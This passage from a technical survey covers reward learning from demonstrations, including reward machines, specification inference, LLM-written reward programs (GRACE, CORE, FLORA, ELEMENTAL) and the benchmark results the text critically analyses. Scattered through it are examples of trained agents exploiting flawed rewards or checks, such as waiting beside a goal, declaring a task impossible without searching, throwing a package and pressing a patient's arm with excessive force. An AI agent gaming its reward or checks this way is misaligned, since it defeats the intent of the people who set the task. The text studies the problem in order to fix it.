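The paper's only test on live animals used 200 recorded paths of thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. When allowed two nodes, the solver found a single machine, which changes node when the mouse reaches the water. This structure is plausible, since biologists had observed that the mice drink first and then explore or go home. But the learned rewards explain little of what the mice did. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, and the researchers had to raise them to 0.05 before they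 could take logarithms. The policy derived from these rewards differs from the mice's by 2.66 on the paper's measure, compared with 2.97 for random movement.

The solver could handle the arm's 17.4 million states only because the labels were known, so the number of variables didn't depend on the number of states. If it also had to find the labels, the labelling function alone would need about 70 million variables for four symbols. In either case, the arm's runs were too short for the guarantee to apply. They lasted 160 steps, and the bound for three nodes is 157 million.

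### Temporal logic and a preference for simple tasks

These methods need so much data partly because they treat all machines of the same size as equally likely. Related research infers specifications, which give 1 for success and 0 for failure, from a few demonstrations.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, whose search picked the drying rule from 930 candidates, also used an almost flat prior. It excludes specifications that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random actions would, and gives the rest equal probability. Their formulas describe the past with the operators "historically", "once" and "since". The drying rule becomes "whenever the robot is recharging and has once been in water, it has not been in water since it last dried off".

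They prefer specifications to numerical rewards because specifications are safer to combine and reuse. In their example, the tile rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning led the robot to a recharging tile without touching lava. When they removed one recharging tile, the same rewards made a path through lava the best choice. A specification that forbids lava allows no such trade-off, and new rules can be added to it with "and".

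In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) improved the likelihood with a model in which the expert's choices can't depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. Computing this likelihood in a simple way would take time exponential in the length of a run. They reduced this to polynomial time by storing the possible runs in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that merges identical parts.

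*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* covers all finite automata over a given set of symbols and favors small ones. Like the length prior for reward programs, its score weighs an automaton's size against how well it explains the demonstrations.

Suppose the current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", and a wet robot visits the drying tile although a direct path to the recharging tile was open. The detour is surprising under that guess, so the algorithm marks the direct path as a failure and uses a SAT-based program to list the smallest automata that agree with that label. It picks one as the new guess and repeats the process, occasionally returning to an earlier good guess.

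In an 8×8 grid, given one unfinished demonstration and the knowledge that the robot must recharge and avoid lava, the algorithm found a probable automaton that included the drying rule in fewer than six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge of the task, it also learned that touching lava means failure. The full searches took 353 and 542 seconds, most of which went into planning for each new automaton. Enumerating automata by size took longer (820 and 617 seconds) and found less probable ones.

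Both learned automata still differed from the true one in places, mainly because the differences barely changed behaviour in that grid. With so few demonstrations, the preference for small automata decides among those that fit the behaviour equally well. If the task forbids a kind of tile that the grid doesn't contain, the smallest automaton will leave that rule out.

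## Let a language model write and revise the reward code

Grammars, sketches and labels contain only the knowledge of keys and doors that an engineer puts into them. A language model is trained on a great deal of text and code, so it can often guess what a key is for, and it can write the reward in ordinary Python. Sapora and colleagues use a language model in GRACE ("Generating Rewards As CodE") to infer reward programs from demonstrations. In their grid tasks, the programs perfectly separated the expert's successes from other states, but agents trained on these programs sometimes failed.

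### Evolving rewards before language models

GRACE is an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worst. Researchers have searched for rewards automatically since at least 2009, when Singh and colleagues separated the reward that trains an agent from the fitness by which its designer judges the result. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study, Singh's group tried every candidate in turn. Each candidate assigned a value from a fixed range to each combination of a few features, such as the agent's hunger.

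In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector searched for reward functions with genetic programming, which edits programs at random, for instance by replacing a branch of the syntax tree. Random edits seldom improve a program, and the researchers could judge each new reward only by training an agent on it, so the search needed many training runs. Bougie and colleagues later searched for symbolic rewards that fit expert data, for settings where no designer's score is available.

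A language model can make edits that are less random. Given a reward program and some states that the program scores wrongly, the model can return a version that corrects those errors.

### From trajectories to a reward program

GRACE starts with expert trajectories and trajectories from a random agent. It then works in three phases:

1. The language model reads some of the expert trajectories and writes a first set of reward programs.
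2. The search repeatedly picks a program and asks the model to correct it.
3. An agent trains on the best program for a limited number of steps. Its trajectories join the negative ones, and the search returns to phase 2.

The model can also clean the data first by marking which of the expert's states solve the task. The expert's other states then count as negative examples too.

The fitness of a program $r$ is the score of an AIRL classifier that uses the program as its reward:

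$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ the set of negative states, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the agent's probability of taking the action it took. Suppose the agent chooses at random among seven actions, so that $\pi$ is always 1/7. A program that gives 3 to expert states and −5 to negative ones has a fitness of −0.05. A program that gives 3 to expert states and 0 to negative ones has a fitness of −2.09, although it also ranks every expert state above every negative one. If a bonus for partial progress raises the reward of the negative states to 0.5, the fitness falls further, to −2.54. The formula therefore penalizes the intermediate rewards that help an agent learn.

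Sapora and colleagues report fitness values of up to 1.0, which this formula can't produce, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. They use 1.0 to mean that every expert state received a higher reward than every negative state. Their plots more aptly label this number "accuracy".

To choose which programs to revise, GRACE draws them at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{f(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{f(r')}}$$

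so the program with fitness −0.05 is about 7.6 times as likely to be drawn as the one with −2.09. The model then receives the program's source code, a random sample of the states it scores badly, and the reward it gave to each. The model can also write a debugging function for itself, and the search adds that function's output to later prompts. After each generation, the old and new programs compete together, and only the best survive. Sapora and colleagues used a population of 20 for 100 generations. The language model also chooses the program's constants, unlike in FLORA, the system from *Beyond Pixels*.

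An optional step reshapes programs that rank states well but train agents badly. The language model receives whole expert trajectories with the current reward at each step, and rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. Sapora and colleagues used this on OpenTwoDoors, a grid task where the agent must open two doors in order. Agents trained on the first program got stuck, while those trained on the reshaped one learned faster and performed much better in the end.

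Someone first has to notice that the agent is failing. In a benchmark, the true success rate makes this obvious, but a person who has only demonstrations would have to judge by watching the agent.

### Eight demonstrations in BabyAI

BabyAI is a set of grid levels in the style of MiniGrid, each with a short instruction such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three they designed. They took demonstrations from a program that solves the levels optimally and negative trajectories from an untrained agent. A BabyAI run ends when the agent completes the task, so they counted only the last state of each demonstration as positive, and eight demonstrations gave GRACE eight examples of a finished task.

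With eight negative trajectories, accuracy on new data averaged 0.59 after one demonstration, 0.70 after two, 0.81 after four and 1.00 after eight. Negative trajectories mattered less, since accuracy was still 0.95 with eight demonstrations and only one negative trajectory.

The researchers then trained agents for 10 million steps on GRACE's rewards, on the true reward, and on GAIL's learned reward. The true reward here is the level's own sparse reward. The table shows the share of runs in which the trained agents succeeded:

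| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
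| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-task | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Success averaged 0.71 with GRACE, 0.68 with the true reward and 0.47 with GAIL over the 20 separate levels. In the multi-task test, a single reward program has to read the instruction and reward the agent for carrying it out. Scores in this test are so much higher than the averages that its mix of levels probably leaves out the hardest ones.

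On OpenDoorLoc, GoToDoor and one other level, agents trained with GRACE's rewards do much better than agents trained with the true reward. This is possible because the true reward is sparse, while a program can also reward the agent for getting closer to the goal.

In the multi-task setting, the model wrote many new functions in the first ten generations and then mostly reused existing ones across tasks, such as a function that finds the agent's position. A person has to check a shared function only once, even if several tasks use it.

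### When perfect accuracy is not enough

Accuracy reached 1.0 on every level, but agents trained on the programs succeeded less than 36% of the time on seven of them. On six of these seven, agents trained on the true reward succeeded at most 31% of the time. Those six levels seem too hard for this training algorithm to learn in 10 million steps, so results on them are weak evidence of whether GRACE found the right reward.

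OpenMatchingDoor is more informative. The room contains one key and several doors of different colours, and the agent has to open the door that matches the key. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded 79% of the time, so the level can be learned, but agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded only 35% of the time.

The negative trajectories may explain this. They come from an untrained agent, which seldom opens any door, so a program that rewards opening a door of any colour would rank almost all the states correctly. An agent trained on that program would have no reason to look at the key. The accuracy test uses more trajectories from the same sort of agent, so it would not reveal the mistake.

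Sapora and colleagues describe errors of this kind on other levels. In OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order of the doors. In SortColors, where the agent must move two balls into each other's rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. The researchers say a relevant negative trajectory, which phase 3 is meant to supply, easily fixes such mistakes. They left phase 3 out of the BabyAI experiments because they judged it unnecessary, but the OpenMatchingDoor result gives some reason to doubt that judgment.

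A program can also identify success correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. One program they print, for reaching an object, gives 100 when the object is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to it. An agent standing next to the object but facing away gets 0.5 per step. With the discount of 0.999 used in training, delaying the 100 by one step lowers its value by only 0.1, so the best policy under this program is to wait beside the object until the run is nearly over and then turn round. This agent would still score 100% on success rate, which doesn't measure speed. Rewarding the change in distance, with potential-based shaping, would remove the incentive to wait.

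### Walking robots

MuJoCo, a physics simulator, is a harder test of the language model because a state is a list of unlabelled numbers. Here GRACE did use phase 3, adding new trajectories from the agent ten times. The model's debugging function compared statistics of the expert and negative trajectories, such as the mean and spread of each number. Finding a reward took about 2,000 model calls per task.

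Average returns over five training runs were:

| Task | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

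GRACE's lead over GAIL with 200 demonstrations is small on the first three tasks. On Walker, for instance, the standard deviation across GRACE's runs is around 600, several times its lead. On Humanoid, both neural methods did better than GRACE, so the paper's claim that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines on all tasks is overstated. Sapora and colleagues suspect that GRACE did worse there because the language model has trouble reasoning over the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state.

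The smaller Qwen model, whose weights are public, did about as well as GPT-4o, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one company's model.

The printed program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is short but has a misleading comment. The comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of the first number in the state, but the code below it adds twice the value to the reward. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2, and a later line subtracts another 0.5. Positive values also lower the reward, so the program favours values near zero. It also rewards high values of the sixth number, which is forward speed in the usual layout of Hopper's state, though the code doesn't label it.

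### A timer on a phone

The third test used recordings of people operating the Clock app on Android phones, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of running and pausing a stopwatch. Accuracy again reached 1.0, but the negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so a program could score highly just by recognising the Clock app.

Sapora and colleagues then trained an agent on three matching tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. GRACE's reward and the true reward gave similar learning curves. But the whole plot covers only success rates from about 0.68 to 0.72, so there wasn't much room for either reward to do better than the other.

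The printed timer program is much easier to follow than the Hopper one. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 for the exact time. According to a comment, the right digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started. A person can read that comment and decide whether they wanted that rule. They might also notice that the program defaults to one minute if the instruction contains no number.

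### What the model already knew

GRACE receives no description of the environment or of what counts as success, but it uses the agent's instruction as well as trajectories. The BabyAI program printed in the paper reads the instruction and stops with an error if there isn't one. The prompt for identifying successful states also refers to the instruction. An instruction like "Go to the red ball" nearly states the task, so the demonstrations mainly show how the numbers in the grid represent a red ball, and that "go to" means standing in front of it and facing it.

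BabyAI's code is also public, so it may have been in the language model's training data. Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels for this reason, including PlaceBetween, where the agent has to put one object on a square between two others. The results are inconclusive because agents failed on PlaceBetween and SortColors even with the true reward. On OpenMatchingDoor, the only new level agents could learn, those trained with GRACE's reward did less than half as well as those trained with the true reward.

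Some evidence suggests that GRACE learns details from the examples. An early BabyAI program had a wrong colour code and no entry for boxes, and the search fixed both within ten generations. Testing on new levels protects against the language model reproducing a memorised reward function, but these levels consist of keys, doors and coloured balls, like the old ones, so its general familiarity with this kind of world could still help. A stricter test would renumber the objects and replace the words in the instructions with invented ones.

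Relying on the language model's prior knowledge is fine if the aim is to get a good reward from few demonstrations, but the number needed depends on how familiar the task is. Eight may be enough for a task that resembles thousands of others on the internet, and far too few for an unusual factory process.

The comparison with GAIL on BabyAI is also unequal. GRACE's programs read a grid of integers that give each object's type, colour and condition, such as whether a door is locked. GAIL's reward model was a small vision-language model that had to infer these from images. This must account for some of the difference between 8 and 2,000 demonstrations, but we can't tell how much. The MuJoCo comparison is less affected, and GRACE's advantage there is much smaller.

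### Small tests for the steps of a task

*CORE* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also turns demonstrations into code, for agents that use websites and phone apps. It does give the language model the task's goal. The model picks out the key steps of an expert's run, such as adding an item to a wish list, and for each one writes a short Python function that returns 1 if a trajectory contains that step and 0 otherwise.

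The agent then attempts the tasks itself, and the functions sort its attempts:

- If an attempt passes every test, it becomes training data.
- If it passes only some, but the environment reports success, the agent has found another way to do the task. The model writes tests for the new route and adds them as an alternative.
- If it passes none, the model looks for a different goal that the attempt would have achieved, and the attempt becomes an example of that.

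After three rounds, an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 6.0% for DigiRL, a reinforcement learning method. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, it rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. With a different base model, the method only tied with DigiRL on AndroidWorld, at 6.9%. The method also needs a success signal from the environment before it can accept a new route, and someone with only demonstrations may not have one.

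Tests of individual steps can catch shortcuts that a test of the outcome misses. In one task, the agent has to look for a recipe that doesn't exist. AndroidWorld's own check accepted an agent that declared the task impossible without looking. The tests from the demonstration also required the agent to open the recipe app and search.

### Starting from a description and a score

Eureka and its successors use a similar evolutionary loop, but they start from a description of the task and usually have a score for each trained agent. GRACE has to get the equivalent of both from examples.

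Judging programs by training agents is slow. In robotics, *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) estimates that one evaluation takes hours and a full search takes hundreds of hours. GRACE can make thousands of revisions because it scores a program on stored trajectories and trains an agent only occasionally. However, its score can miss problems that training would reveal, as it did on OpenMatchingDoor.

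Researchers have proposed many refinements to the Eureka loop, but most of them don't seem to matter much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods with equal amounts of agent training. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped, including simple ones like summarising the feedback and letting the model see the last few rounds.

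A task score also captures little about how an agent should behave while doing the task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that a humanoid robot trained on Eureka's reward delivered a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it gently. In the benchmark study, nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, but both human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

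An expert's demonstrations would at least contain evidence about gentle pushing. A search can use that evidence only if its score depends on how the agent behaves along the way. GRACE's BabyAI experiments counted only final states as successes, so they would have scored a thrown package and a pushed one the same.

### Choosing programs by comparisons

Judging which of two runs is better is sometimes easier than demonstrating the task. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026; unrelated to CORE) uses such comparisons to choose between reward programs. It gives the example of a robot that learns to drive in a nail by hitting it with the hammer's handle. A search based only on the nail's position will favour a reward that leads to this behaviour.

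Their score is the share of comparisons that a program predicts correctly:

$$F_p(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y_0\,\mathbb{1}(R(\tau_0) > R(\tau_1)) + y_1\,\mathbb{1}(R(\tau_1) > R(\tau_0))\,\big]$$

Here $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are two short stretches of behaviour, and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward the program gives to a stretch $\tau$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $(y_0, y_1)$ are (1, 0) if the first stretch is better, (0, 1) if the second is better, and (½, ½) if neither is.

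A single comparison can rule out both an exploitable reward and an empty one. In DoorKey, suppose someone prefers a run that reaches the goal to one that keeps dropping the key and picking it up. A program that rewards reaching the goal gives the preferred run more reward and scores 1, while a program that rewards every pickup favors the other run and scores 0. A program that always returns 0 also scores 0, because it never gives one run more reward than another.

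Ni and colleagues test four programs in each of five rounds and score them without training an agent from scratch. They then add a neural reward, learned from the same comparisons, to capture anything the code misses. The combination outperformed earlier methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks. The code and the neural reward can each contribute between −0.5 and 0.5 per step, so the neural reward can cancel the code's completely, and someone who reads the program sees only half of what the agent is trained on.

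Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use comparisons to avoid wasted training in a racing game. Training their reference agent fully takes about ten days on a data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Even the shortened runs in their search, at a fifth of that length, would take about two days each. Before training, they score each candidate program by

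$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

where $P$ is the number of stored comparisons it predicts correctly and $n$ is the total. A program that gets 15 out of 20 right scores 0.5, one that gets them all wrong scores −1, and only the highest-scoring programs go on to training. A vision-language model then compares videos of the new agents, and its verdicts join the store. In the first round the store is empty, so the filter has nothing to go on.

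This produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. The search began with a written description of the task, and one of the researchers gave feedback on the best agent in each round.

In both systems, a model makes the comparisons by watching videos, and some things are hard to judge that way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark score for simple arm movements (0.78), but only weakly for care tasks (0.36), where success can depend on forces a video doesn't show. The paper predicts that vision-language models will have the same difficulty. If the model can't tell a gentle touch from a painful one, a reward program can predict every comparison correctly and still ignore the difference.

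## Handle camera images and raw simulator output

A reward program for DoorKey reads facts such as "the door was just unlocked". A camera supplies only colour values, and a physics simulator supplies long lists of positions and speeds, like those that caused problems for GRACE with the humanoid. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out that, outside simulation, the variables that describe progress are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. A reward program therefore needs a component that first converts the raw data into symbols, and any errors in that conversion carry over into the reward.

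### Ways to get the symbols

One option is to use a model to detect events in the images. In *RM-VLM*, a language model writes a reward machine from a task description, and a vision-language model acts as its labelling function. Because the labels are sometimes wrong, the system keeps a probability for each node and rewards changes in the expected total earned so far. Suppose picking up the key is worth 0.3. If the probability that the agent has the key rises from 0 to 80%, the agent gets 0.24. If the next image lowers it to 10%, the agent loses 0.21, so the reward from a brief misreading mostly cancels out.

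Other systems obtain the labels with less guesswork but need more input. *RM-VLM* mentions one that writes the labelling function from the environment's source code and another that learns it from hand-labelled trajectories. A logic solver can infer the labels from an expert's policy, but only when there are few states.

Geometry is another source of symbols. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025), a vision-language model takes a person's command and a set of points in the scene and writes reward code that uses those points. The robot trains in a simulated copy of the scene before acting in the real one.

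### FLORA: a reward from five videos

FLORA, the system from *Beyond Pixels*, also uses points, but it learns from demonstrations. A person or an object detector marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the lid of a box, in a reference image. This takes about a minute for each kind of task. At the start of every run, an image-matching model finds the same objects, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA converts the points to coordinates centred on an object, so moving the box and the gripper together hardly changes the program's input.

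The program reads the current points and those from the start of the run. It returns a potential, which measures progress, and the current stage of the task. For opening a box, it might look like this:

```
potential(points now, points at start):
    d = distance from gripper to lid
    a = angle the lid has turned since the start
    if a < ?1   ->  0.3 × (1 - d / ?2),    stage "reach"
    otherwise   ->  0.3 + 0.7 × (a / ?3),  stage "open"
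```

A language model, GPT-4.1, writes the program's structure and suggests initial numbers. Bayesian optimisation then improves the numbers by fitting a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and using it to choose a promising setting to try next. It needs no gradients, so it works even when the program contains conditions.

The score adds up three terms over the demonstrations:

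$$\mathcal{J} = \sum_{\tau} \big[\lambda_1 C_{\text{stage}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{prog}} + \lambda_3 C_{\text{pbrs}}\big]$$

$C_{\text{stage}}$ is the share of steps at which the program's stage matches a label from GPT-4.1, which labelled 84.7% of steps correctly. $C_{\text{prog}}$ is the rank correlation between the potential $\phi$ and time. $C_{\text{pbrs}}$ is the share of steps at which $\gamma\phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(o_t)$ is not negative, where $o_t$ is the set of tracked points at step $t$.

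FLORA fits the numbers in each program on three of the five demonstrations and uses the other two to check whether the program's structure generalises. The language model then receives the best programs, their scores and plots of their potentials, and writes new versions. The whole search takes one to eight hours per task. On a peg-insertion task, the full method scored 8.95, tuning the numbers alone scored 8.74, and revising the program alone scored 7.69, so most of the gain came from tuning the numbers.

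All three terms use only successful runs. A potential that simply rose with time would do well on the last two whatever the robot did. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the program with a neural network that had the same inputs and score. The network's potential followed time slightly better than the program's (0.99 against 0.97) but was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random runs (0.60 against 0.80). The program's restricted form seems to contribute something that the score doesn't. When the researchers moved the objects, the gap in ranking shrank to 0.52 against 0.57, which is weak support for their conclusion that symbolic structure is the decisive factor in generalisation.

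The same weakness appears with bad demonstrations. On a lever-pulling task with shifted objects, the program's ranking score was about 0.9 even when three of the five demonstrations were noisy. When all five were noisy, the score fell to 0.13, but the correlation with time was still 1.00.

### Does the milestone term preserve the optimal policy?

FLORA infers only the shaping part of the reward, a learned potential that it adds to a given yes-or-no success signal. On the real robot, that signal comes from a classifier. This kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so it can't correct the error if the classifier mistakes a half-open box for an open one.

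Plain shaping has an awkward consequence. A robot that lifts a peg and drops it on the last step ends with the same low potential as one that never lifted it, so both runs have nearly the same return. Xu and colleagues blame this for unstable training. Their remedy divides the potential's range into $K$ levels and records the highest level reached so far, $m_t$. Each new level, or milestone, adds a bonus to a second potential $\Psi(m)$, and the full reward is

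$$R'_t = R_t + \gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) + \gamma\Psi(m_{t+1}) - \Psi(m_t)$$

They state that for any discount below 1, every optimal policy under this reward is also optimal for the original task.

The claim still holds when $m_t$ carries memory, because the proof treats the milestone as part of the state. The two added terms are then ordinary shaping with the potential $\phi + \Psi$. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar argument for potentials that depend on the whole history. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that such a guarantee holds only if the state includes everything the potential depends on, so the learner should be able to observe the milestone.

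For runs that never end, the claim is therefore correct, but later penalties cancel the bonus. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 1, the agent receives 0.99 on reaching the milestone and then loses 0.01 on every later step, which adds up to exactly 0.99 after discounting. Xu and colleagues write that the milestone term is zero between milestones, but that is true only without discounting, and their theorem requires discounting.

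Real runs end, so the guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end. Otherwise, a run of $N$ steps leaves the term $\gamma^N[\phi(s_N) + \Psi(m_N)]$, which can change the optimal policy, as Grzes showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). FLORA's theorem and proof sketch both omit this condition.

Adding the condition would undo the milestones' purpose, because the last step would take back every bonus. As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, all runs that miss the goal then have the same return again. Without the condition, failed runs keep their bonuses, and these can favour the wrong strategy. Suppose four milestones are worth 0.25 each, and ignore discounting and the local potential $\phi$:

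| | Fast method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 50% |
| Milestones reached when it fails | 0 | 3 |
| Average success reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average with milestone bonuses kept | 1.20 | 1.375 |

The robot should use the fast method, but the shaped reward favours the careful one.

The leftover is harmless if runs end only in success and every success ends with the same total potential $C$, because it then just multiplies the success reward by $1 + \gamma C$. The learning algorithm must also treat a time limit as an interruption and estimate what would have followed. The problem returns if runs can end in any other way, such as a safety stop after a dropped object.

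*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* uses the bonuses without letting them bias the final policy. One learner explores using the biased reward, while a second learns from the same experience using only the original reward. The second learner's policy is the final one, and it converges to the optimum if the algorithm can learn from another policy's actions.

In FLORA's own tests on two multi-stage tasks, training was faster and more stable with milestones than with plain shaping. This is evidence that milestones help learning, but it doesn't show whether the optimal policy stayed the same.

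The potential also assumes that progress never has to be reversed. When a peg jams, the robot must pull it back, and the local term penalises that. If the theorem's conditions hold, the robot recovers the penalty when it reinserts the peg, so the penalty only slows learning. Tasks with several valid orders, such as attaching four table legs, cause similar trouble if all the demonstrations use the same order.

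### FLORA's results in simulation and on a robot arm

Xu and colleagues used eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five demonstrations each. They compared FLORA with neural reward models, of which the strongest was ReWiND. It had trained on a large robotics dataset as well as the same demonstrations. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ordering of 30 runs and the ordering by Meta-World's own detailed reward:

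| Test condition | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera turned 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA's ranking also declines when the scene changes, and its lead is small with new objects. Agents trained on its rewards still reached a success rate of 96% on the four simple tasks and 42% on the four difficult ones, where the best alternative reached little more than half that rate.

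The researchers then trained a real Franka arm on three tasks. The policies started from demonstrations too, five for the first two tasks and 20 for the light bulb. Successes out of 20 were:

| Task | Training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a box | 60 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
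| Insert a peg | 60 min | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |

ReWiND had caught up with FLORA on the first two tasks by 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage on those tasks is speed. Only FLORA had any success with the bulb.

The researchers also reused the box reward under changed conditions, training a policy for 30 minutes each time. Out of 20 trials per condition, FLORA's policies succeeded 20 and 19 times after shifts of 5 and 10 cm, 15 times with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 times with two new boxes. ReWiND's policies succeeded 10, 0, 2, 0 and 0 times, in the same order. FLORA's results are strong for five demonstrations, though all the boxes had the same hinge mechanism.

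The demonstrations have to be varied. In the lever task, the ranking score for shifted objects fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions. Tracking also degrades when something hides the objects from the camera.

### Evolving programs that detect events

FLORA's language model has to define stages in terms of moving points. With a library of event detectors, it could write "the balls collided" instead. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr build such libraries for the two-dimensional physics puzzles PHYRE and I-PHYRE and for the pool physics simulator PoolTool.

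Each detector is a program that reads a record of the simulation and marks the steps at which an event occurs. A person or a language model names twelve events, such as "cushion rebound". For each name, a language model writes and revises detector code in an evolutionary search. Nobody labels any examples. A candidate's score is

$$\nu = \rho + \eta - \lambda - \psi$$

where $\rho$ measures whether runs with similar motion also have similar detected events, $\eta$ measures how much the detector differs from those already in the library, and $\lambda$ and $\psi$ penalise long and slow code.

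The event's name doesn't appear in this formula, so a detector called "cushion rebound" could score well by detecting something else. To reduce such errors, Memery and Subr combine detectors from ten searches, giving more weight to those whose events help a model match a written summary to the right run. Some bad code still scored well, including a pool detector with fixed thresholds that reported a continuing state at every step instead of an event. They conclude that the score is useful for ranking detectors but doesn't fully measure their quality.

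A language model then writes a reward program from a stated goal rather than from demonstrations. The program combines events with "and", "or" and "not", and can test the order and number of events and the distances between objects. The reward is the average score of the program's top-level conditions, so partial success earns some credit.

One printed example shows why a readable program is useful and why someone needs to read it. The goal is to pot the 9-ball in the lower-left pocket without touching a cushion. The program has five conditions: the cue ball curves around the black ball, it then hits the 9-ball, nothing rebounds from a cushion, the 9-ball enters the correct pocket, and the cue ball stops near a certain point. The goal doesn't mention the curve or the stopping point. A straight shot that does everything the person asked would fail the first two conditions and score between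 0.4 and 0.6. A shot that hits nothing would score at least 0.2 for avoiding the cushions.

Memery and Subr tested ten goals in 100 pool layouts, using a random search of 50 to 1,000 shots to maximise each reward. They counted successes with separate hand-written checks. The reward programs led to more successes than all-or-nothing rewards at every search size.

The detectors also helped language models choose actions directly. When a model with 27 billion parameters received events from earlier attempts as feedback instead of images, its success rate rose from 49% to 86% in PoolTool, from 45% to 56% in I-PHYRE and from 13% to 22% in PHYRE. Evolving the detectors may not be essential. In PoolTool, with a different model choosing the shots, the success rate was 73% with detectors written directly by a coding agent and 81% with evolved ones. Each library of detectors works only in its own simulation.

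### Let a model write the features and demonstrations set the weights

Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, do start from demonstrations. A vision-language model receives the simulator's code, a task description and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a Python function that computes features $\phi(s)$, such as the distance from a robot's hand to a handle. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights $\theta$ in the reward $\theta^T\phi(s)$. It adjusts them in the direction

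$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

If the expert's runs contain more of a feature than the agent's runs do, that feature's weight goes up. The agent trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. Afterwards, the vision-language model revises the features based on the remaining differences.

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine simulated robot tasks, with five demonstrations each from trained policies. The table gives the task score for five of them:

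| Task | Inverse RL without written features | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
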